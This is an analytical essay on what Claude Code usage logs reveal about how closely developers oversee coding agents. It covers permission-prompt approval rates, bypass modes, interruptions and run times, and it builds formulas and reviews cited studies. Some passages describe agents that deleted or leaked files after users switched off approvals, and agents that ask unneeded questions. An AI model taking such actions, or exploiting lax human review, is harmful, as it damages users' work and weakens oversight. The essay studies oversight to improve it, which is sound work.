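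Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used a model to infer people's strategies for relying on an AI that helps them classify images. Most experiments of this kind ask people for their own answer before showing the AI's. Tejeda and colleagues wanted to avoid this step because people rarely work that way outside the laboratory. Their model uses a person's performance without the AI to estimate how likely they were to classify an image correctly alone. It then uses their results with the AI's help to infer how often they adopted its answers. In a second experiment, they did ask for people's own answers first, and the inferred strategies closely tracked what people did.

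A model doesn't always need the user's own answer, but it does need a way to estimate what that answer would have been. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) does this by assuming that a new person decides like an average person, then updating that assumption using some of their independent decisions. Product logs usually don't contain independent answers or comparable tasks that the user did without the agent. They also lack trust reports, self-confidence ratings and, in most cases, a record of which actions were good.

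Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 collect the user's own answer before showing the AI's advice. Without that answer, researchers can't tell whether a user who decided correctly changed a wrong answer because of the AI or had agreed with it from the start. They also can't tell whether a user who decided incorrectly gave up a right answer because of the AI or had already made the same mistake.

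Imagine two more developers, Grace and Hugo, who each allow the same ten commands after the same short waits. All ten commands are good. Each time, Grace had worked out what she would run, and the agent's command matched. Hugo didn't understand any of the commands. Their logs are identical, so no model can distinguish the two developers using only those ten rows. The eleventh command would delete the wrong folder, and Grace refuses it while Hugo allows it.

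Adding hidden causes to the model, such as fatigue or mistaken beliefs, makes it more realistic but harder to compute. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which infers a person's beliefs and mental limits from the history of an interaction, finds the exact calculation intractable, partly because the number of possible mental histories keeps growing.

### Judging the behaviour or estimating the trust

Min Hun Lee's *From Accuracy to Readiness* (March 2026) proposes evaluating teams of people and AI from traces of their interaction instead of from reported trust. Its measures include "accept-on-wrong", which is how often users agree with the AI when it is wrong, and "changed-to-wrong", which is how often they abandon a correct answer for an incorrect one. Another, the reliance slope, measures how much a user's acceptance depends on whether the AI is right.

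There is a good case for measuring behavior from traces. A bad action causes the same damage whether the user allowed it out of trust, boredom or fear of missing a deadline. Reported trust is a poor guide to what people will allow, and traces can be collected without interrupting anyone with a form. But these traces contain much more than ordinary product logs. Measuring accept-on-wrong requires knowing when the AI was wrong, and measuring changed-to-wrong requires the user's initial answer. An analyst could use Claude Code's export to calculate how often and when users refuse actions, which Min Hun Lee also proposes to track, but not to calculate either error measure.

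The opposite response is to estimate trust and trustworthiness separately and compare them. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi built a chatbot that does this while people use it for hiring, financial and legal tasks (*CRiDiT*, September 2026). It calculates a human trust score, *H*, and a machine trustworthiness score, *M*, both between 0 and 1. It diagnoses overtrust if *H* − *M* is above a set threshold, and undertrust if the difference is below the negative of that threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, scores of *H* = 0.8 and *M* = 0.5 would count as overtrust. The chatbot then shows the user a warning and sends the underlying language model an extra prompt, such as a request to explain itself.

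To produce *M*, a human observer marks events as positive or negative and rates their severity. The system converts each mark into three amounts: support for the AI being trustworthy, support for it being untrustworthy, and undecided. It combines the evidence using a rule that stops many positive marks from outweighing a serious negative one, then adds half the undecided amount to the support for trustworthiness. With the published settings, a single negative mark would on its own give an *M* of about 0.28 at the highest severity and about 0.35 at the lowest, a surprisingly small difference.

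A separate trust score could reveal, before the AI makes a serious mistake, that a user expects too much of it, whereas the behavioural measure accept-on-wrong can only count mistakes that have already happened. Trust also matters for its own sake. Patton points out that someone who has to depend on a system they distrust may suffer more stress and divert attention from other work to monitor it.

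CRiDiT is still far from measuring calibration reliably. Over 15 sessions and 144 logged steps, Ding and colleagues found three faults in their own design. *M* starts from a general benchmark that may have little to do with the task, and the thresholds meant to make the system react sooner to higher risks didn't do so. The system also responds to overtrust with explanations, although correcting the AI's output had narrowed the gap in all six cases where they observed it.

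Another problem is that *H*, the "human trust" score, mostly measures reliance. The system calculates it by giving users' ratings a weight of 15.5% and their adoption of the AI's output a weight of 84.5%. Erin, who hands her database work to an agent she rates at 40, would probably get a higher score than Femi, who rates it at 80 but does the work himself. Giving the ratings most of the weight would fix this, but someone would have to keep asking users for ratings while they worked.

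## What approval rates show

The approval rate, the share of permission prompts that users allow, is the simplest number to take from the logs. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, it reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It took this as a sign that "many users are clicking through reflexively rather than reviewing each command". But careful users would produce a similar rate if nearly every command was fine.

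### The published figures

Anthropic also found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as `python:*`, which allows any command that starts with the Python interpreter. Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as practically equivalent because a Python program can delete files too. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

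62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% is hard to interpret because it includes both people who once silenced the prompt for running tests and people who silenced every prompt. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a small group of people who start many sessions could account for most of it.

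Anthropic's earlier 2026 article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. If Anthropic measured both figures the same way, refusals more than halved in a few months, from 7% to 3%. But neither article explains which prompts Anthropic counted. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings when auto mode launched required approval for every file write and shell command. A rate that includes file edits could easily differ from a rate for shell commands alone. The models also changed between the two articles, and some users moved to auto mode and stopped seeing most prompts.

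Standing rules also affect the approval rate, usually by lowering it. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts and refuses 7. Half of the prompts are for running tests, which she always allows, so she writes a rule for them. The next 100 actions produce only 50 prompts, and she still refuses 7. Her approval rate has fallen from 93% to 86%, although she would judge every action as before. The overall rate also falls when people who approve everything switch to bypass mode, because their approvals are no longer counted. If the rise to 97% is real, it happened despite both effects.

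### From 97% to reflexive clicking

Anthropic's argument has four steps:

1. Users approve 97% of permission prompts.
2. People who reviewed every command would refuse more than 3% of them.
3. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do push back when they are paying attention.
4. Many users are therefore approving commands without reviewing them.

Anthropic states every step of the argument except the second, which is essential. Whether that step is true depends on *q*, the share of proposed actions that are bad. If 1 command in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer would refuse 1 in 100, and users who refuse 3 in 100 are stricter than necessary. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

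Anthropic hasn't published *q* for these prompts, but auto mode's decisions allow a rough estimate. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one action that auto mode blocked. Suppose each of those sessions had one blocked action, and an average session had 20 actions for auto mode to review. Then auto mode blocked 1 action in 200, or 0.5%. The 20 is a guess, and auto mode sometimes blocks actions it should allow and allows actions it should block, but *q* would have to be six times this estimate for a perfect reviewer to refuse 3%.

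However, auto mode checks for dangerous actions, and users also refuse actions for other reasons. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. If a bad action is any action a fully informed user would refuse, *q* could be several times the share of dangerous actions. The second step of Anthropic's argument might then hold for unwanted actions but not for dangerous ones, and its case for auto mode is mainly about the dangerous ones.

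The conclusion that *many* users click reflexively needs even more evidence, because the 97% is an average over all prompts. Everyone might refuse about 3% of the time, or 60% of the prompts might go to people who approve everything and 40% to people who refuse 7.5% of the time, which also gives 3% overall. In the second case, a large group of users may need protection from their own habit of approving everything, while the rest would lose a check they use if the prompts were removed.

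### Why people reject plans

The comparison with plans is meant to rule out the possibility that Claude Code's users approve whatever appears on the screen. It does that quite well, although rejecting a plan is different from refusing a command.

According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, a user who doesn't want to approve a plan can choose "No, keep planning" and tell Claude what to change. So a developer who sees no danger in a plan may well reject it just because she wants a different name for a database column. She could also open the plan in her text editor, change the name herself and then approve it, in which case the approval wouldn't show that she had disagreed.

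Repeated revisions of the same plan also raise the rejection rate. A 39% rejection rate means about 64 rejections for every 100 plans that users approve. A developer who sends a plan back three times before approving it has a rejection rate of 75%, even if all three rejected drafts were safe.

A permission prompt gives people much less to have preferences about. Anthropic's documentation shows a prompt for permission to run `npm test`, a common command for running a project's tests. The user can answer "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again", "Yes, and switch to auto mode" or "No". None of these answers revises the command, and three of the four let it run. Some other tools would produce more informative logs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of how agents ask for approval, describes an option in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, that lets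 users edit an action's details before approving it. A log of those choices could distinguish users who wanted to change an action from users who rejected it.

Plans are also more worth reading than prompts, because a plan may cover an hour of work while a prompt covers a single command, so a minute spent checking a plan can prevent a much larger loss. People who use plan mode often choose it because they want a say in how the agent does the job. We would therefore expect even someone who read plans and commands equally carefully to reject far more plans.

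### What the rate implies about bad actions

We can work out exactly how much an approval rate reveals. Let *g* be the share of good actions that users approve and *b* the share of bad actions that they approve. Good actions make up 1 − *q* of all prompts and bad actions make up *q*, so the overall approval rate is

*A* = (1 − *q*)*g* + *qb*

The log gives us *A*. For safety we want to know *b*, and rearranging gives

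*b* = (*A* − (1 − *q*)*g*)/*q*

Since *g* can't be more than 1, *b* must be at least

1 − (1 − *A*)/*q*

where 1 − *A* is the refusal rate. If this comes out negative, the approval rate sets no lower limit on *b*.

If users approve 97% of actions (*A* = 0.97) and 1% of actions are bad (*q* = 0.01), the formula gives a lower bound of 1 − 3 = −2 for *b*, the share of bad actions approved, so *b* can be anything from 0 to 1. Users might refuse every bad action and approve 97.98% of the good ones, or approve every bad action and 96.97% of the good ones. Because *g*, the share of good actions approved, differs by only about one percentage point between these cases, an analyst would have to know *g* to within about a tenth of a point to estimate *b* to within 10 points.

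If *q* is 0.10, however, *b* must be at least 0.70. The table gives the minimum *b* for several values of *q* at both approval rates Anthropic has reported.

| Share of actions that are bad (*q*) | Least share of bad actions approved if *A* = 93% | Least share of bad actions approved if *A* = 97% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 20% | 65% | 85% |

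If users refuse 30 of 1,000 proposed actions and 100 of the 1,000 are bad, they approved at least 70 bad ones. If only 10 are bad, the 30 refusals could include all of them. The approval rate therefore proves that users approved some bad actions if *q*, the share of proposed actions that are bad, is larger than the refusal rate, but not otherwise.

Suppose two developers, Iris and Jonas, each see 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for bad actions, and each refuse 30, so both have an approval rate of 97%. Iris refuses all 10 bad actions, plus 20 harmless ones that she would rather do herself. Jonas never reads the prompts and refuses 30 at random, so on average he refuses 0.3 bad actions and allows 9.7. At $50 per bad action, the figure used earlier for the checking threshold, his approvals cost about $485 and hers cost nothing.

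To tell them apart, somebody has to know which actions were bad, as Anthropic did in its experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A smaller experiment, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), shows how the formula works when *q* is known. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, so *q* was 39% if we count all 7 as bad. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They allowed about 94% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones, for an overall approval rate of about 73%. From that rate and *q* alone, we could work out that *b* was at least 31%. The true figure, 40.3%, isn't much higher because people refused few of the necessary actions.

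If we keep the same *g* and *b* but set *q* to 1%, the approval rate rises to

0.99 × 0.941 + 0.01 × 0.403 = 93.6%

That is very close to the 93% Anthropic reported when it described how users tire of prompts, but these people would be stopping three-fifths of the bad actions. The comparison is generous to users, since someone who sees an unwanted action every two or three prompts has more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one in a hundred. Still, an approval rate in the nineties doesn't look like such strong evidence that users approve actions carelessly.

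In Yan's results, the share of bad actions that people approved also depends on which actions we count as bad. When the agent offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, 30 of the 34 people allowed it. Only 7 allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counts both as overreach because the user had asked for neither, but many people may have been glad of the call. If we stop counting the call as a bad action, the share approved falls from 40% to 32%.

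### The same rate, better and worse decisions

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same problem for people who receive advice from an AI and either follow or override it. It calls the share of advice that a person follows *adherence*. In its main example, an AI gives 10 recommendations, 7 of them correct, and the person follows 7, so adherence is 70%. All 10 final decisions are right if the person follows the 7 correct recommendations, but only 4 are right if the person overrides 3 correct ones instead. With this AI, a person whose final decisions are 70% accurate could also have followed anything from 40% to 100% of its advice.

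Schoeffer and colleagues call it over-reliance when adherence is higher than the AI's accuracy. If we treat a good action as a correct recommendation, the agent's accuracy is 1 − *q*, so over-reliance means that *q* is larger than the refusal rate. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) that they reanalysed, people followed 85.9% of the recommendations of an AI that was right about 67.4% of the time. At least 18.5% of recommendations must therefore have been wrong ones that people followed, and Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that the real figure was 28.5%. The adherence rate alone was enough to show a problem in that experiment because the AI was wrong about a third of the time, far more often than one would expect of a coding agent's routine commands.

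They also calculate how accurate the final decisions can be at each level of adherence. With 97% adherence to an agent that is right 99% of the time, accuracy can only range from 96% to 98%. Iris scores 98% and Jonas about 96.1%, so they look almost equally good. Someone who approved everything would score 99%, higher than either.

But accuracy gives the same weight to refusing a harmless command as to allowing a harmful one. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead when one kind of case is much more common than the other, and they extend their method to measures that weight the errors differently. For permission prompts, we can put a price on each error. Suppose each of Iris's 20 mistaken refusals wastes a minute, at $60 an hour, and each of her 1,000 checks costs $0.20. Her caution costs $220 in total, while approving everything would cost $500 in repairs. Iris is therefore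 right to check, even though checking looks like a mistake if we judge by her approval rate and accuracy.

### Why people approve

Even if an analyst knew how many bad actions a user approves, that wouldn't show how much the user trusts the agent, because trust is only one reason for relying on it. Two surveys of people who work with coding agents, both from autumn 2026, give a good idea of the other reasons users approve actions.

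Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some looked mainly at one detail, such as the file name. People could give more than one of these answers, and they may well have overstated how careful they are.

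Much of the carelessness was selective. In the same survey, 76.6% said they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. More than half said they would never give an agent administrator rights. Someone with these habits might approve hundreds of routine commands in half a second each, then stop to check a risky one. She would be clicking reflexively, as Anthropic suspects, but *b* could still be low.

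Other people approve because a mistake would do them little harm. Three of the interviewees paid less attention when the agent was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can damage. Similarly, 82.2% of survey respondents were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. These people are relying on the sandbox and could have little trust in the agent. Unless the log records that the agent was in a sandbox, their approvals look the same as those of someone who gives a trusted agent access to everything.

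Deadlines have a similar effect on the log. Two interviewees described pressure like that on the developer with the 6:00 release. One said that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything". The other often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish.

Approvals partly reflect trust, along with many other things. In the survey, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant permission if experience or reputation had led them to trust the tool or its vendor, and 31.8% said they supervise an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. Salerno and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because habit, fatigue and the need to keep work moving can all produce them.

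### Approval fatigue

The explanation Anthropic emphasises is *approval fatigue*, in which people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Older research on other kinds of prompt is consistent with this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recounts that few people paid attention to the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate.

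Among the developers who responded to Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% also said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". This could be fatigue or learning. If the first fifty requests to run the tests were harmless, it is reasonable to read the fifty-first less closely. We could tell the two apart only by seeing how developers respond to a request they should refuse.

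The number of prompts probably isn't the whole explanation either. In another of Yan's groups, people set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and received an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the people who had to decide on everything. The group with standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the group with more prompts. If fewer prompts made people more careful, the group with standing rules should have approved a smaller share.

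This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the rules affected which actions people saw, and anyone strict enough to choose "never" didn't get a prompt. Even if we count every automatic block as a refusal and every automatic approval as an approval, 60% of the overreaching actions still went ahead. People finished the whole day in only a few minutes, so the result is weak evidence of how someone would answer prompts for eight hours.

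Some people turn the prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. In 80 of them, the user's decision to let the agent run without asking was a contributing cause. Zhong and colleagues say that these users accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports can't show how common this is, since people rarely write a public complaint about an agent that behaved well. But they do show that someone can choose the setting that looks most trusting while knowing it is dangerous. Anthropic likewise says that many users write broad standing rules for convenience. So a high opinion of the agent may not be why 25% of sessions start in bypass mode, or why, as Anthropic found in February, experienced users choose full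 auto-approve more often.

In 31 of the reports, the prompt didn't contain the information the user needed. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, runs a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show, so a user can read the prompt carefully and still approve something disastrous. A high *b* would then point to a bad prompt, as with the developer who couldn't read database code.

### Careful about code, less careful about actions

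Wu and colleagues found little sign that people who approve actions without much thought are careless in general. They asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

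The 61% sounds worse than it is, because it includes developers who often approved just one of the seven types of action without close review. For any single type, the share of all developers who did this ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Wu and colleagues don't treat it as a mistake, and say it can be reasonable when the action is familiar or low-risk. But the result suggests that we can't infer from someone's approvals how carefully they check the finished work. Some developers may approve actions quickly because they plan to review the code later. That review can catch a bug in the code, but it comes too late to stop a command that deletes a folder or sends a password to a stranger.

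Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The survey didn't measure trust, and knowing about a problem doesn't necessarily reduce trust. Still, if approvals mainly expressed trust, we would expect people who had heard of a problem to approve less.

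Wu and colleagues also asked developers how much autonomy they give agents in 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, compared with only 2.1% for differences between activities. If developers gave agents more autonomy where they were more reliable, and agents were clearly better at some activities than others, we would expect the activity to explain more of the variation.

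Individual developers may still treat activities differently. The remaining 70% of the variation includes random error and cases where one developer gives an agent freedom in testing while another gives it freedom in planning. Both may have good reasons, since the same activity can be far riskier in one company than in another. Developers don't seem to share a view of where agents deserve autonomy, so an approval rate averaged over all of them depends heavily on which developers are in the sample.

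Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more requests without close review, so they weren't compensating for the added autonomy by checking requests more carefully, though they may have been compensating in other ways. In the same survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, and Wu and colleagues suggest that people who supervise this way may pay less attention to approval requests. Someone who approves every request within a second may therefore still be watching the agent and ready to stop it.

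## What interruptions and running times show

When a user has turned off permission prompts, an interruption is one of the few signs in the log that they are still watching. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. The experienced users were also more likely to use full auto-approve.

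Anthropic sees these two trends as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic calls "active monitoring". If that's right, the people who stopped approving each action are still supervising the agent.

In a footnote, Anthropic gives two other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code's default settings also required approval for each action at the time, so new users started out approving every action and had little need to interrupt. The same data offers some support for the first explanation, since users interrupted more often on more complex tasks.

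Anthropic also had Claude read a sample of 500,000 interruptions and group them by reason.

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
| --- | --- |
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

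Only the 32% clearly suggests that the user was following the work and saw a problem, and that figure includes people adding details they had left out of their instructions. Someone can notice that the agent is slow without reading any of its output. In the last three rows, the agent may have done nothing wrong.

These shares cover users of all experience levels. If the mix of reasons is the same for everyone, interruptions to correct the agent or add context rise from 1.6% of turns among new users to 2.9% among experienced ones. But if experienced users interrupt more mostly because they are less patient, such interruptions may not rise at all. A breakdown of the reasons by experience would test the active-monitoring explanation much better than the overall rate does.

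### The steps behind an interruption

Before a user interrupts the agent because of a fault, four things have to happen. Something goes wrong, the user is watching at the time, they notice the problem, and they decide to stop the agent. We can write this as

interrupt rate = *f* × *w* × *n* × *a* + *e*

where *f* is the share of turns in which something goes wrong, *w* is the chance that the user is watching, *n* is the chance that a watching user notices, and *a* is the chance that a user who notices stops the agent. The last term, *e*, is the share of turns that users interrupt for some other reason.

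The table uses invented values to show several ways to get from 5% to 9%.

| | *f* | *w* | *n* | *a* | *e* | Interrupt rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New users | 20% | 40% | 50% | 75% | 2% | 5% |
| Experienced users who watch more | 20% | 93% | 50% | 75% | 2% | 9% |
| Experienced users with harder tasks | 47% | 40% | 50% | 75% | 2% | 9% |
| Experienced users who are less patient | 20% | 40% | 50% | 75% | 6% | 9% |
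| Experienced users with much harder tasks who watch less | 70% | 27% | 50% | 75% | 2% | 9% |

In this example, new users stop the agent for 15% of its faults. Experienced users who watch more stop it for 35%, and those in the last row stop it for 10%. The same rise in interruptions could therefore accompany much better or somewhat worse supervision.

A user who notices a fault may also let the agent finish and correct it afterwards. This seems to be far more common than interrupting. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish logs of their work with coding agents. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns but responded to about 46% with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work. The 46% is approximate because an AI model labelled these responses, and its labels for whether a message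 was pushback matched those of human judges only 79% of the time. Still, someone who rarely interrupts may be checking the agent's work carefully once it stops.

### Longer turns leave more time to interrupt

A user has more opportunity to interrupt a ten-minute turn than a ten-second one. Suppose a running agent has a constant chance *h* per minute of being interrupted. The chance that a turn of *T* minutes finishes without an interruption is exp(−*hT*), so the interrupt rate is

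1 − exp(−*hT*)

A rate of 5% requires *hT* = 0.0513, and a rate of 9% requires *hT* = 0.0943, which is 1.84 times as much. If experienced users' turns are 1.84 times as long, their interrupt rate will be 9% even if they are no more likely to interrupt in any given minute. For example, 45-second turns would only have to become 83-second turns. (This treats all turns as equally long. If a few turns are much longer than the rest, the lengths have to grow by somewhat more.)

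Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, gives some idea of how much turn lengths differ. Each prompt set off about 5 actions in a typical novice session and 12 in a typical expert session. If every action takes the same time, expert turns are 2.4 times as long, and a constant *h* would raise the interrupt rate from 5% to 11.6%. Experts would have to interrupt less often per minute than novices for their rate to be only 9%.

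The difference is much smaller between sessions with the same kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model. In that comparison, the number of actions grew by 9% for each step on a five-point scale of expertise, or about 41% from bottom to top. That would raise the interrupt rate to only 7%, which accounts for half of the increase Anthropic observed. Also, expertise in this study means knowledge of the task, so someone can be an expert on their first day with Claude Code. We can't tell from these figures exactly how much of the increase comes from longer turns, but it could easily be a large part. Comparing interruptions per minute of running time would be fairer.

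### Refusals and questions that replace interruptions

Users who approve each step can also stop the agent by refusing an action. Suppose Kemal objects to what the agent is doing in 9 of every 100 turns. In Manual mode, he refuses an action in 4 of them and interrupts in the other 5. In full auto-approve, he has no prompts to refuse, so he interrupts in all 9. His interrupt rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though he objects just as often. An analyst would have to count refusals and interruptions together to avoid this problem. For the same reason, interrupt rates from before and after August 2026, when auto mode became the default on most plans, aren't comparable.

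Refusals can also be hard to tell apart from interruptions. In the data from Baumann and colleagues, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just as the agent finished a plan, although that step makes up only 0.1% of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code asks the user to approve the plan at that point, so some of these interruptions may be rejected plans.

The agent's own questions also affect how often users interrupt. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for passwords or other access (12%) and getting approval (11%).

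Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of when it is uncertain, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Each question, whether or not it was needed, ends the turn and gives the user a chance to correct the agent. We expect users to interrupt an agent less if it asks more questions, even if they watch it just as closely.

Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. This may differ from Anthropic's result partly because the two studies counted questions differently. The example of a clarifying question that Baumann and colleagues give comes from a special tool that offers the user a set of answers, whereas Anthropic had Claude judge why each turn ended, a method that could also count questions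 in ordinary text. The Baumann sample is also unusual because it consists of early adopters of a logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from that tool's own project.

### How long the agent runs

Running time looks like a more direct measure of how much independence people give an agent. In the February report, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only 1 turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January.

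Anthropic focuses on these longest turns because they show the most ambitious uses of the product, but their length is very sensitive to changes in who uses it. Suppose some people run long, unattended jobs, and 5% of their turns last more than 45 minutes. Nobody else's turns last that long. If these people account for 1% of all turns, only 0.05% of turns last more than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is below 45 minutes. If their share grows to 2%, the 99.9th percentile reaches 45 minutes without anyone changing how they work. Anthropic suggests that the later fall may have come from a doubling of the user base and from people returning to work projects after the holidays. Similar changes could have contributed to the rise.

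The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic argues that better models are therefore unlikely to be the only cause, and that users' growing trust may be another. But its chart shows a seven-day average, which would spread any sudden jump over a week. People may also take a while to switch to a new model or to work out what it can do. A gradual rise is therefore weak evidence about whether the models or the users changed.

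The model's speed also affects how long a turn lasts. *AgentTime* (2026) compares two agents that had to rebuild existing programs. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 17.5, yet their work passed a similar share of the tests, 65.1% and 60.5%. If a user gave both agents the same job and the same freedom, one agent's logged turns would be almost five times as long as the other's. Subagents, which are helper agents that work in parallel, also change the length of a turn. Three subagents working at once for 15 minutes can do work that would take one agent 45 minutes.

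A long turn may also mean that nobody was there to stop it. If an agent gets stuck in a loop while the user is at lunch, the turn could last 45 minutes, although the user would have stopped it after two. The turn would look like greater autonomy in the log, even though the user never decided to grant it.

### Whether users grant too little autonomy

Anthropic claims there is a deployment overhang, meaning that agents could work more autonomously than they do. It bases this partly on the increasing length of the longest turns and partly on results from its own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

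This is better evidence than turn length because it includes a measure of how well the agent did, although Claude judged both the difficulty and the success. But it doesn't show that staff were giving the agent too little freedom. If the agent made fewer mistakes, staff had fewer reasons to intervene, and their reliance may have kept pace with its reliability. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real coding sessions, supports this explanation. An AI model simulated the user, and more capable agents needed less correction from it. The simulated user couldn't interrupt a turn, so this result covers only corrections between turns.

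Anthropic treats more interruptions among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring, and fewer interventions among its own staff as a sign that the agent can work more independently. Both interpretations could be correct, because the first is based on a comparison of users with different amounts of experience and the second on changes at one company over time. But neither a rise nor a fall in the rate has a fixed meaning. In the formula above, the staff figure could have fallen because *f* fell, which would be good, or because *w* fell, which would not be.

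The third piece of evidence is a comparison with time horizons estimated by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. METR (2026) put the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, so a lot of autonomy seems to go unused.

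However, METR's figure is the time a person would need for a task, while Anthropic's is the time the agent ran. An agent might take 20 minutes to finish a task that would take a person five hours, and the user who delegated it would have used all of the model's measured ability in a 20-minute turn. Anthropic points out this difference and says in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across the two measures. Yet its main text concludes that "together they suggest" people give models less latitude than the models can handle. Baumann and colleagues similarly compare a 55-minute turn, the 99.9th percentile in their data, with a later METR estimate of 12 hours.

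Even if the units matched, a time horizon wouldn't show how much autonomy people should grant, because the AI fails half the time on tasks of that length. By the threshold worked out earlier, if half the results are bad and a check catches every fault, skipping the check makes sense only when checking is more than half as much trouble as a failure.

The time horizon is also very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR says that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Difficulty rises much more from 30 minutes to 5 hours than from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases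 in time. The gap is also becoming harder to measure as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities they test are rising quickly and getting harder to measure.

Many turns are short because the request is small. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, 18.2% of prompts asked the agent to explain existing code or behaviour. If a developer asks what a function does and gets an answer in 20 seconds, the turn is short even though the developer didn't limit the agent.

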